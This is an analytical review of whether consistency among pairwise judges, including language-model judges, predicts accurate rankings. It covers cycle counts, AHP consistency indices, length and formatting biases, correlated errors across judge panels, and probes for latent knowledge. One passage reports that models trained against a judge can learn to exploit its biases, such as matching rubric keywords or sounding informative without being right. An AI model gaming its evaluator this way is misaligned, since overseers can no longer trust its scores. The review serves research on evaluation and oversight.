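When a judge contradicts itself because its criteria shift, whether it is at fault depends on what the overseer asked for. A judge told to put accuracy first is at fault if it sometimes lets clarity outweigh accuracy. A judge asked only which answer is "better" has broken no instruction, and its circular preferences may show that the overseer has not decided how to weigh one quality against another.

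## What do contradictions prove, and what does their absence prove?

A circle proves that the judge made a mistake only if the items have a true order. Suppose they do, and that the true order is A, B, C with no ties. The judge can get each of the three comparisons right or wrong, so there are eight possible outcomes:

| Comparisons the judge gets wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Ranking A, B, C |
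| A–B | Ranking B, A, C |
| B–C | Ranking A, C, B |
| A–C | Circle |
| A–B and B–C | Circle |
| A–B and A–C | Ranking B, C, A |
| B–C and A–C | Ranking C, A, B |
| All three | Ranking C, B, A |

When a judge compares three items in pairs, a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) always contains one or two wrong verdicts, but it doesn't show which ones are wrong. Of the seven ways to get at least one verdict wrong, five produce no circle, including getting all three wrong.

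### How many errors a circle count proves

Circles can share a verdict, so ten circles do not prove ten errors. With *n* items, each pair belongs to *n* − 2 triples, and one wrong verdict can therefore create at most *n* − 2 circles. This sets a minimum for a judge with *T* circular triads:

$$\text{wrong verdicts} \;\ge\; \frac{T}{n-2}$$

With 8 items and 14 circles, the bound is 14/6, or 2.33, so at least 3 of the 28 verdicts are wrong. A coin-tossing judge also averages 14 circles but gets about half of its verdicts wrong, so the bound, though valid, can be far below the actual number of errors.

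Dividing this bound by the number of verdicts shows that the share of wrong verdicts is at least one third of the cycle rate. In a large tournament the cycle rate cannot go much above 25%, so counting cycles can never prove that more than about one verdict in twelve is wrong.

An overseer who has the individual verdicts can sometimes prove more errors than the formula does. Suppose six answers fall into two groups of three. Every answer in one group beats every answer in the other, and within each group the answers beat one another in a circle. The formula gives 2/4, so there must be at least one error. But the two circles share no verdict, so there must be at least two. The best lower bound on the number of errors is the smallest number of verdicts one would have to reverse to get a consistent ranking, which is close to what Feng and colleagues counted.

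The same reasoning also sets an upper limit on the number of errors. Each circle contains at least one correct verdict, so *T* circles prove that at least *T*/(*n* − 2) verdicts are correct. The 14 circles therefore prove only that the judge got between 3 and 25 of its 28 verdicts wrong.

To say more, the overseer has to assume something about how errors arise. The simplest assumption is that the judge gets every comparison wrong with the same probability *e*, independently of the others. Adding up the two rows of the table that produce a circle gives:

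$$P(\text{circle}) = e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

| Share of verdicts that are wrong | Expected cycle rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% |

A cycle rate of 9% would then mean that the judge is wrong about 10% of the time, or about 90% of the time.

### When no true order exists

Ties weaken the proof only a little. If A and B are equally good and both are better than C, a circle still requires the judge to prefer C to one of them, which is an error. A circle can be free of errors only if all three items are equally good, or if no true order exists because the criteria conflict or the question is a matter of taste.

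Decision theorists have disagreed about whether a circle is a fault in such cases, and Peter Fishburn changed his mind about it. Brunelli (2015), in *Studying a set of properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, quotes his 1968 advice to re-examine and revise preferences that seem to violate a rational assumption. By 1999, Fishburn still found transitivity convenient but had long "ceased to understand why it should be a cornerstone of normative decision theory".

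Without a true order, the lower bound is still the minimum number of verdicts that any ranking has to override, though those verdicts can no longer be called errors. With 8 items and 14 circles, any ranking an overseer derives will contradict at least 3 of the judge's verdicts. Pokharel and colleagues consider this unfair in itself when the items are people. A household's place in the housing queue would depend partly on how a formula happened to resolve the circles, and this could be true even if the ranking treated demographic groups equally.

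### Reversing every verdict

The table of error rates is symmetrical because reversing every verdict leaves the number of circles, *T*, unchanged. Each circle just changes direction, and a ranking turned upside down is still a ranking. ζ also stays the same, because the maximum number of circles depends only on the number of items.

The consistency ratio (CR) does not change either. Reversing a ratio replaces it with its reciprocal, so "A is twice as good as B" becomes "B is twice as good as A". The matrix already holds that reciprocal on the other side of the diagonal, so reversing every ratio swaps the matrix's rows and columns. This never changes a matrix's eigenvalues, so λ<sub>max</sub> stays the same. In the formula for three items, the reversal turns *t* into 1/*t*, which leaves 1 + *t* + 1/*t* unchanged.

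In the earlier example with ratios of 2, 3 and 4, the CR was 0.016. Reversing all three ratios lowers A's weight from 0.56 to 0.14 and raises C's from 0.12 to 0.63, but the CR is still 0.016.

Brunelli treats this property, the inversion axiom described earlier, as desirable. All 11 indices he reviewed have it, including the geometric index, Koczkodaj's index and even Barzilai's relative error, which fails two of the original axioms. He argues that reversing preferences changes their direction but not their structure, and that inconsistency depends on structure. He mentions customer surveys, where two people may well hold opposite preferences. Neither is mistaken, so it makes sense to call them equally consistent. But if the question is which answer contains fewer factual errors, one of two opposite judges is wrong whenever the other is right, and each of these indices still gives both judges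 the same score.

A reversed judge could result from a simple bug, such as a script that records the loser as the winner. A few pairs with obvious answers would expose it. A judge that ranks by some quality the overseer did not ask about is harder to detect.

### Judges that follow a single score

A judge that gives each answer a score and always picks the higher one never contradicts itself, whatever the score measures. If A scores higher than B, and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. Ratio judgments can also be consistent whatever the weights measure, since the ratios between any positive weights form a perfectly consistent matrix.

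Suppose an overseer wants the answer with the fewest factual errors, but the judge always prefers the longer answer:

| Answer | Words | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 620 | 5 |
| B | 480 | 1 |
| C | 350 | 3 |
| D | 210 | 0 |
| E | 90 | 2 |

The judge ranks them A, B, C, D, E. There are no circles, so ζ is 1, and if the judge reports the ratios of the word counts, the CR is 0. But it gets only three of the ten pairs right (B–C, B–E and D–E), and it puts the least accurate answer first. Suppose a second judge gets nine pairs right and makes one mistake, preferring A, the worst answer, to D, the best. That mistake alone lowers ζ to 0.4, as in the earlier five-answer example. An overseer who chose the judge with the higher ζ would pick the first judge, which counts words.

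Real judges usually combine a bias with some genuine judgment and some noise, and the bias can improve the index. Take a Bradley–Terry judge comparing three answers with strengths of 1, 0 and −1. Its preferences form a circle 12.7% of the time. Now suppose the best answer is the shortest and the worst is the longest, and the judge's preference for length changes the strengths by −3, 0 and +3, to −2, 0 and 2. This reverses the correct order but doubles the gaps, so the chance of a circle falls to 2.8%.

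Position bias can cause contradictions, but a steady preference for length does not. Length, formatting and authorship are properties of an answer, so a judge that favours them can add the same amount to the answer's score in every comparison. The effect of position bias on an answer's score varies because the same answer comes first in some comparisons and second in others.

Single scores can also mislead outside AI. Many communities in the United States have ranked homeless households with the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that gives each household a score. Apart from ties, a ranking by that score has a ζ of 1. But Pokharel and colleagues cite studies that found the tool had racial bias and weak predictive validity. A language model that reproduced the tool's scores exactly would reproduce that bias and still look perfectly consistent. Pokharel and colleagues concede that their diagnostics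 cannot detect this kind of bias.

Their random-order judge is an extreme case because its score means nothing, and on average half of its verdicts are wrong. An overseer can detect it by running it twice, but only because it reshuffles the households for each run. If it shuffled once and kept the list, its ranking would also repeat perfectly, and it would pass both tests.

### Stable and shared errors in language models

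Language-model judges have biases of this kind. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that they prefer longer answers more strongly than people do and favour their own outputs. Reward models also favour longer answers.

Formatting may matter more. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points. The bias towards markdown was 0.76 and 0.72 for two Google models, 0.68 for a Claude model and 0.40 for a Llama model, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o. Position bias was at most 0.04 for all five. To check whether markdown was simply easier to read, two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but in this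 experiment the bias that causes circles was tiny and the one that doesn't was large. (A low average position bias does not rule out the many flipped verdicts that Feng and colleagues found, since flips in opposite directions cancel out.)

Stronger models are less biased towards length. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) padded answers with fixed, harmless text and measured a length bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax. It also tested juries made up of a single model, and the jurors' errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. So when such a judge is wrong, asking it again will usually produce the same wrong verdict.

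Self-preference can arise because a judge and the model it judges make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges marking other models' answers as right or wrong tended to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. This inflated the scores of weaker models and, in some cases, of models from the judge's own provider. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), drawing on earlier work, puts judges' preference for their own model family at 10% to 25%.

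A bias becomes more damaging once a model learns to exploit it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* warns that systems can optimise their answers to match the keywords in a judge's rubric instead of improving their quality. An experiment in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) suggests how much this could reduce a judge's accuracy. Its judges compared answers to questions about images and tended to prefer the more informative answer. The more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of the original pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to just above guessing. Both results are very close to the 68% and 50% that a judge would have scored by ignoring the image and always choosing the more informative answer. Training a model against such a judge could change the mix in the same way,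 as the model learned to sound informative whether or not it was right. The cycle rate need not rise, because ranking answers by informativeness, like ranking them by any single score, produces a consistent order.

Consulting several judges helps less than one might expect, because they make many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. The judges were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

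$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The three judges therefore provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Ten weaker judges, built from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that another panel of nine was equivalent to 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one item.

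Different kinds of judge can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a specialised decision model. It lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible reason. This points to a weakness in all these figures, because a wrong label makes every judge that gets the item right appear to share an error. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random labelling mistakes barely changed the correlation for their ten weaker judges. Such mistakes would matter more for the three strongest, since they are wrong on only about 8% of pairs.

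### Consistency as a test for truth

Researchers have had a similar argument about whether consistency can reveal what a language model knows. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) claimed that truth satisfies consistency conditions that few other features inside a model are likely to satisfy. Its method takes a question, adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and reads the model's internal activations for each. A probe, which is a small classifier, then learns to turn the activations into probabilities *p*<sub>yes</sub> and *p*<sub>no</sub> by minimising this loss, without any labels:

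$$\left[p_{\text{yes}} - (1 - p_{\text{no}})\right]^2 + \min\{p_{\text{yes}},\, p_{\text{no}}\}^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy these conditions perfectly. For example, suppose the probe sets *p*<sub>yes</sub> to 1 and *p*<sub>no</sub> to 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and does the opposite for all the others. Both terms are then zero, even though the probe's outputs don't depend on the correct answers. The argument parallels the one about judges that follow a single score.

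Their experiments showed that this happens in practice. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, the probes could no longer tell positive reviews from negative ones, and many sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. When the added text gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead. The reversal problem also appeared, because a probe's output does not show which end of its scale means "true". The original method used labelled answers to decide.

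Farquhar and colleagues doubted that stricter consistency conditions would help. A language model can represent what other people believe, and those beliefs may be just as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

The most encouraging result comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). Its algorithm uses no human labels. It searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct labels for mathematics and common misconceptions, and better than training on crowdsourced labels for deciding which of two answers was more helpful and harmless. But when the "better" poem was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, the algorithm did no better than guessing, because the model did not associate the sun with good poetry.

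The same paper has an example of consistent but inaccurate people. Five annotators read pairs of blog posts and said which one a man had written. They never contradicted themselves by choosing A over B and also B over A, but they were right only 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the algorithm.

In later work, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues could not reproduce the algorithm's results on two of its datasets. They also warned that such techniques may fail when people hold a prominent and consistent belief that is wrong. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) then tested a range of methods on harder data. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, most methods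 lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the tense of a solution usually lowered accuracy by less than two points. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than the facts.

Consistency helped in these experiments when truth was already the most prominent feature of the data. Telling a judge what to look for gives an overseer some reason to expect that feature to be the most prominent one for the judge. The index gives no such reason, because length and formatting are prominent too, and a judge could be consistent by following either of them.

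### What an index can expose

An index can still show that a judge is bad. If a true order without ties exists, a perfect judge produces no circles, so a single circle proves that the judge is imperfect. Pokharel and colleagues describe consistency as a basic requirement for trust. That claim is weaker and easier to defend than the one in operations research that consistent people are likely to be experts. Circles among far pairs are the strongest evidence against a judge, because each one requires an error on the widest pair or on both of the others, and a competent judge rarely makes such errors.

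A consistency index correctly identified GPT-3.5-Turbo as a faulty judge. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, its high rate of non-transitive verdicts when near-even results were counted as ties was a sign of its serious position bias.

Failing a consistency test should therefore change an overseer's mind more than passing one. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of bad judges and 2% of good ones have a cycle rate above 10% on a set of easy comparisons, and that a new judge is equally likely to be good or bad. If its cycle rate is above 10%, the chance that it is bad rises from 50% to 95%. Otherwise, that chance falls only to 38%. A stricter limit would catch more judges that make random errors, but none that consistently rank by the wrong score.

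## Do more consistent judges give better rankings?

A judge can follow the wrong score with perfect consistency, so consistency does not guarantee a good ranking. Consistency could still be a useful sign if most mistakes cause contradictions. To test this, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. Operations researchers invent the true weights and simulate a judge's errors, while researchers who study language models compare a judge's ranking with a human ranking.

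### A third mistake that helps

In Grzybowski's example, an extra error improves the weights because it partly offsets two others. A decision maker comparing four options rates option 1 as 3.14 times as good as option 2, when the true ratio is 1.84, and option 3 as 4.15 times as good as option 4, when the true ratio is 1.9. The first error lowers option 2's weight and the second raises option 3's, so option 3 overtakes option 2. The decision maker then also overrates option 2 against option 3, at 1.94 instead of 1.32, which moves both weights back towards their true values.

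| | True | Two errors | Three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of option 1 | 0.460 | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Weight of option 2 | 0.250 | 0.209 | 0.230 |
| Weight of option 3 | 0.190 | 0.218 | 0.197 |
| Weight of option 4 | 0.100 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| Average error of the weights | 0 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| Geometric consistency index | 0 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

These are geometric-mean weights. The paper's table for three errors repeats the weights for two errors, but its average error is correct. The paper's average errors for Saaty's eigenvector weights, 0.0342 and 0.0258, do not quite match its matrices. Recalculating them gives 0.032 and 0.020, a larger improvement.

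The effect is stronger when the decision maker must use Saaty's scale. After rounding, the third error raises the consistency index (CI) from 0.017 to 0.058 but cuts the average error of the geometric-mean weights from 0.036 to 0.017. Both matrices pass the 10% rule, but an overseer who chose the more consistent one would get weights with about twice the average error.

In a second example, rounding makes a matrix perfectly consistent but wrong. The decision maker knows the exact weights, which are 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. The nearest values on Saaty's scale make options 1 and 2 equal, options 3 and 4 equal, and options 1 and 2 each twice as good as option 3 or 4. The resulting weights are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, with an average error of 0.025. Starczewski (2023) notes in *Simulation Research on the Relationship between Selected Inconsistency Indices Used in AHP* that practitioners nevertheless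 treat consistent matrices as free of error.

### Simulated judges

Constructed examples do not show how often such things happen, so Grzybowski ran three sets of simulations. Each drew true weights at random, calculated the correct ratios, introduced errors into some of them and compared the indices with the error in the resulting weights. He reported rank correlations, which are 1 when two quantities always rise together and 0 when they are unrelated.

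He first introduced an error into one ratio and steadily increased it. In every run, every index rose with the error in the weights. If a judge makes a single mistake, any of the indices will track how much it distorts the weights.

Next he kept the size of the errors fixed and increased their number. He multiplied one ratio after another by the same factor, between 1.1 and 1.8, until all of them were wrong. Another error usually made the weights worse but not always: the rank correlation between the number of errors and the error in the weights was between 0.81 and 0.93. The indices did much less well. The table shows their average rank correlation with the error in the eigenvector weights:

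| Index | 4 items | 7 items |
|---|---|---|
| Saaty's CI | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Geometric consistency index | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Koczkodaj's index | −0.18 | −0.07 |
| Grzybowski's index | 0.36 | 0.61 |

Koczkodaj's index, a maximum, hardly responds when errors of the same size accumulate. Grzybowski's own index, an average, did best.

This design helps to explain the low figures, because every error factor is above 1 and so favours the item listed earlier. Suppose a judge overstates the ratios of A to B and B to C by a factor of 1.5 but gets A to C right. The direct and indirect ratios of A to C then differ by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. If the judge also overstates A to C by 1.5, they differ by a factor of only 1.5, but the weights are further from the truth. The last few errors therefore make the matrix more consistent but less accurate, because they complete a bias towards the first-listed items.

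The third set was the most realistic. Each ratio had a small random error, one ratio in three quarters of the matrices also had a large one, and the computer rounded everything to Saaty's scale. Grzybowski sorted 240,000 four-item matrices into 15 classes by their CI. The table shows five of the classes:

| CI | Average error of the weights | Range of the middle 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.006 to 0.035 |
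| 0.027 to 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.014 to 0.062 |
| 0.072 to 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.017 to 0.076 |
| 0.094 to 0.105 | 0.042 | 0.017 to 0.075 |
| Above 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.017 to 0.063 |

On average, very consistent matrices give better weights, but above a consistency index (CI) of about 0.07, the weights stop getting worse as inconsistency increases. The 10% rule sets the limit for four items at a CI of 0.09, so matrices that fail the rule are no worse, on average, than those that narrowly pass.

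With Grzybowski's index, the average error kept rising through all 15 classes, from 0.019 to 0.042. Errors still varied widely within each class. In the most consistent class, a tenth of the matrices had errors above 0.038, and in the least consistent class, a tenth had errors below 0.019. The choice of index mattered less for larger matrices and made almost no difference above seven items.

Later work supports the general trend. Starczewski (2016), in *Relationship between priority ratios disturbances and priority estimation errors*, varied the size of the random errors and the shape of their distribution, and found that the shape made little difference. With five items and one common type of distribution, the typical relative error in the weights rose from 7% to 9% to 13% as the standard deviation of the judge's errors rose from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3. Larger random errors produce both more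 inconsistency and less accurate weights, so the two tend to occur together.

In *Analysis of Pairwise Comparison Matrix Inconsistency Characteristics* (2021), Starczewski simulated whole decisions with three to seven criteria and found a stronger link between inconsistency and error than for single matrices. Regression models based on Saaty's index explained over 80% of the variation in the error, and those based on Grzybowski's index explained nearly all of it. He warned that the agreement would be lower in practice because he had fitted the models to grouped data.

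The same caution applies to *On estimation of priority vectors derived from inconsistent pairwise comparison matrices* (Kazibudzki, 2022), which proposes a new index and reports rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between this index and the average error. These correlations compare 16 class averages, and averaging removes most of the variation that an overseer with a single matrix would face. For absolute errors, the paper also pools matrices with four to nine items. Weights add up to 1, so they and their errors tend to be smaller when there are more items, and some of the correlation may come from the number of items alone.

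Most of these simulated judges make random errors around the true ratios, and none prefers longer answers or misunderstands the question. These conditions favour the indices, but even here a single matrix's index is only a rough guide to how good its weights are.

### Why close pairs matter less

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that the usual checks of language-model judges give too much weight to close pairs. These checks measure how often a verdict flips when the answers are swapped, how often verdicts break transitivity, and how often they match human verdicts.

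The argument starts from the Bradley–Terry model. For two items whose strengths differ by Δ:

$$\ln P(\text{stronger wins}) - \ln P(\text{weaker wins}) = \Delta$$

If Δ is 0.2, the odds that a judge picks the stronger item are 1.2 to 1, so the judge is almost as likely to pick the weaker one. If Δ is 4, the odds are 55 to 1, and picking the weaker item is strong evidence of an error.

How much a wrong verdict affects the ranking depends on whether other errors cancel it. When a judge has compared every pair, the Bradley–Terry model ranks items by their number of wins, so reversing a verdict moves one win from one item to the other, whether the two are close or far apart in quality. Errors on close pairs do less harm because they tend to cancel out. An item in the middle of the order has close rivals both above and below it, so the wins it wrongly takes from those above can offset the wins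 it wrongly loses to those below. Errors on far pairs don't cancel because they always move wins from strong items to weak ones.

An extreme case shows how large the difference can be. Two judges each compare every pair among 100 items. One picks the wrong item in every pair up to 10 places apart in the true order, and the other does so for every pair at least 57 places apart. Each gets all other pairs right.

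| | Errors on close pairs | Errors on far pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, out of 4,950 | 945 | 946 |
| Items that tie for first place | 11 | 44 |
| Items that tie for last place | 11 | 44 |
| Cycle rate | 2.9% | 24.6% |

Both judges are right on 81% of pairs. But the first puts 78 items in their exact places, and the second can do little more than split the items into a top half and a bottom half.

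Brocai and Becker's claim that far pairs barely affect any of the usual checks is true of flip rates and agreement rates, which count every pair equally. But a count of circular triads gives more weight to errors on far pairs, as the earlier five-answer example showed. In practice, most circular triads may still come from close pairs, because judges make many more errors on them.

Brocai and Becker made a similar point with a simulation. They drew human verdicts from the Bradley–Terry model and built judges that matched exactly 60% of them. The judges differed only in which verdicts they disagreed with. Judges whose disagreements were more concentrated on far pairs produced rankings that matched the true one much less well. Part of the reason is that the simulated human was often wrong about close pairs, so disagreeing with it there may do no harm. But the effect was even stronger when they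 used a simulated human whose errors did not depend on the gap.

The differences shrank when the simulated judges agreed with the human more often. Agreement of 60% is poor by current standards, since the best judges Hossain and colleagues tested were right on more than 90% of pairs. For judges that accurate, it matters less which pairs they get wrong.

### Six judges and two sets of texts

Brocai and Becker then tested real judges on texts that people had already rated. One set contained 200 school reading passages, which teachers had compared in pairs for ease of understanding. The other contained 200 student essays with scores from 1 to 6. Six small or inexpensive models judged each pair in both orders.

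In the table, consistency is the share of pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Close pairs are the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in human score, and far pairs are the quarter with the largest. Accuracy is the rank correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one.

| Texts and judge | Consistency, close pairs | Consistency, far pairs | Non-transitive triples | Accuracy |
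|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Passages** | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72% | 90% | 10.7% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 96% | 9.9% | 0.83 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70% | 92% | 6.6% | 0.76 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% | 97% | 4.9% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 27.2% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% | 7.8% | 0.83 |
| **Essays** | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 74% | 85% | 15.6% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62% | 84% | 13.8% | 0.67 |
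| Ministral 3 3B | 65% | 94% | 7.5% | 0.73 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 77% | 94% | 3.6% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19% | 53% | 29.3% | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 95% | 5.8% | 0.74 |

Gemma 3 4B ranked the passages nearly as accurately as GPT-5.4 nano, even though it was much less consistent. When the two texts in a pair swapped places, Gemma changed its verdict on 78% of all pairs, compared with 22% for GPT-5.4 nano. Gemma almost always chose the first text. Its few stable verdicts were mostly on far pairs, and they were enough to recover a rough order.

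Strict circles made up 0.0% of triples for every judge on both sets, so all the judges would have had the same perfect score on a cycle rate, even though their accuracy ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. This is probably mostly because Brocai and Becker counted a pair as a tie when a judge's two verdicts on it conflicted, and a triple that contains a tie cannot be a circle. The sample also seems to have been small. The published percentages fit a total of roughly 240 triples for the passages and 225 for the essays. If those totals are right, a true cycle rate of 1% could still have produced no circles.

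Nearly all the non-transitive triples involved ties. Usually A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. The share of non-transitive triples correlated at 0.93 with inconsistency between the two orders, so it measures almost the same thing.

Across the 12 combinations of judge and text set, the measures predicted accuracy to very different degrees:

| Measure | Rank correlation with accuracy | p-value, corrected for five tests |
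|---|---|---|
| Consistency on far pairs | +0.90 | 0.001 |
| Share of non-transitive triples | −0.61 | 0.17 |
| Consistency on all pairs | +0.56 | 0.20 |
| Consistency on close pairs | +0.25 | 0.89 |

Brocai and Becker conclude that intransitivity is too weak a signal for choosing between models, but 12 data points from only six judges are too few to support that conclusion. A correlation of −0.61 is substantial, with a p-value of about 0.04 before the correction. The data are compatible with anything from a strong link to almost none, and Brocai and Becker acknowledge that their test had little power to detect moderate effects. The result for far pairs is much firmer. However, Brocai and Becker used human scores to identify those pairs, so an overseer would need either some labels or items whose quality obviously differs.

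SAGE, the label-free test suite by Feng and colleagues, has an easy and a hard set of answers. If Brocai and Becker are right, a judge's results on the easy set should predict how well it ranks better than its results on the hard set do.

### From simulated noise to housing and triage

Pokharel and colleagues found a close link between consistency and accuracy in simulation. They generated tournaments of 20, 50 and 100 items from a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced strengths, and set the noise so that ζ averaged from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. At every tournament size, the ranking matched the true one better as ζ rose. Three methods of turning verdicts into a ranking gave almost the same results.

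ζ and accuracy are closely linked because, in this design, only the spacing between items determines how often the judge errs. More noise must therefore lower both.

Repeatability also depended on the number of items. At a ζ of 0.5, two independent runs ordered about 22% of pairs differently with 20 items and about 10% with 100. In larger tournaments each item faces more opponents, so random errors average out more.

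Pokharel and colleagues then turned to real cases: housing records from St. Louis and emergency patients from a Boston hospital. Each judge compared a random 40% of the pairs, then did so again with a fresh random 40%. The table gives ζ, followed by the share of pairs that the two rankings put in a different order:

| Cases | Llama | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 561 young people | 0.92; 3.8% | 0.85; 5.6% | 0.84; 3.8% |
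| 698 families | 0.87; 6.0% | 0.82; 5.8% | 0.79; 3.5% |
| 500 emergency patients | 0.90; 5.3% | 0.84; 5.2% | 0.82; 5.1% |

Llama was always the most consistent model and Qwen always the most repeatable, including on a fourth set of 325 single adults. Pokharel and colleagues therefore conclude that choosing a model by only one of the two measures can mislead.

The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. Llama and Qwen were almost equally repeatable for young people, and all three models were within 0.2 percentage points of each other for emergency patients. The table shows a clear gap between models only for families. Each figure also comes from a single pair of runs, so it is hard to know how much it would vary.

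The results for the families show that a less consistent judge can produce a much steadier ranking. Qwen's cycle rate was about 5% and Llama's about 3%. With 698 families and 40% of the pairs, each family has about 280 comparisons, so noise on that scale matters little. The experiment doesn't show which ranking was better. The emergency records included nurses' urgency scores, but the published results compare each model's rankings only with one another.

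### A jury that learns which judges to trust

The best evidence in favour of consistency comes from *Who can we trust?*, which combined the verdicts of eight small open-weight models. Its method extends the Bradley–Terry model by giving each judge *k* its own number σ<sub>k</sub>:

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)/\sigma_k}}$$

The item strengths are the same for all judges. The larger a judge's σ<sub>k</sub>, the less it responds to differences in strength and the closer its probabilities are to one half. The method estimates the strengths and the σ values together from the verdicts, without human labels. It then treats 1/σ<sub>k</sub> as the judge's reliability and gives more reliable judges more influence.

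The study compared this learned reliability with the judges' cycle rates and, separately, with how well each judge's own ranking matched human scores:

| Correlation of learned reliability with | News summaries | Chat replies |
|---|---|---|
| A low cycle rate | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Agreement with human scores | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The figures of 0.90 and 0.93 do not by themselves show that consistent judges are accurate, because both quantities come from the judges' verdicts. The figures of 0.72 and 0.67 do involve human labels. The study does not report the correlation an overseer would most like to know, between a low cycle rate and agreement with people, but the published figures limit what it can be. If learned reliability has correlations of *a* with one quantity and *b* with another, the correlation between those two must lie within:

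$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

For the summaries, this gives a range from 0.35 to 0.95, and for the chat replies, from 0.36 to 0.90. Among these eight judges, the more consistent ones tended to agree better with people, though the link could be anywhere from modest to very strong.

The cycle rates may include position bias. For one quality of the chat replies, the study reports an average cycle rate of 0.44. This is above the possible maximum for a single tournament, because each conversation had six replies and a tournament of six can have at most 8 cycles among its 20 triples, a rate of 0.40. The study may have counted cycles before combining the verdicts from the two orders. In that case, A can beat B in one order and lose in the other, so a single triple can count as two cycles. Some of the correlation would then reflect a link between accuracy and position bias.

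Giving reliable judges more influence helped only slightly. It raised the jury's average rank correlation with human scores from 0.494 to 0.505 on the summaries and from 0.585 to 0.599 on the chat replies. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, scored 0.504 on the summaries and up to 0.637 on the chat replies. An overseer with enough labels to identify that judge could have done about as well or better by using it alone.

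### When consistency predicts accuracy

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they held different things constant. Comparisons are fairest when all the judges see the same items. Brocai and Becker pooled two sets of texts, which can mislead. For example, Ministral 3 14B had fewer non-transitive triples on the essays than on the passages, but it ranked the essays less accurately. Splitting their published figures by text set gives a rank correlation between intransitivity and accuracy of −0.54 for the passages and −0.77 for the essays. Both figures are rough because each set has only six judges, but both are negative, as expected if more consistent judges rank more accurately.

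For consistency to indicate better rankings, the judges' errors also have to come mainly from noise. Suppose 100 answers have true strengths with a standard deviation of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. An unbiased but noisy judge that follows the model will make about 15% of the triples circular. Yet once it has compared every pair, the fitted strengths will have a correlation of about 0.97 with the true ones. A second judge has no noise, but it adds to each answer's quality an equally large preference for something irrelevant, such as formatting style. It never makes a triple circular, and its ranking has a correlation of only 0.71 with the truth. More comparisons reduce the effect of noise but not of bias, so in a large tournament a cycle rate may measure the less important kind of error. *Who can we trust?* acknowledges a related weakness in its method, which cannot distinguish a majority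 of jurors who share a consistent bias from a majority that is right.

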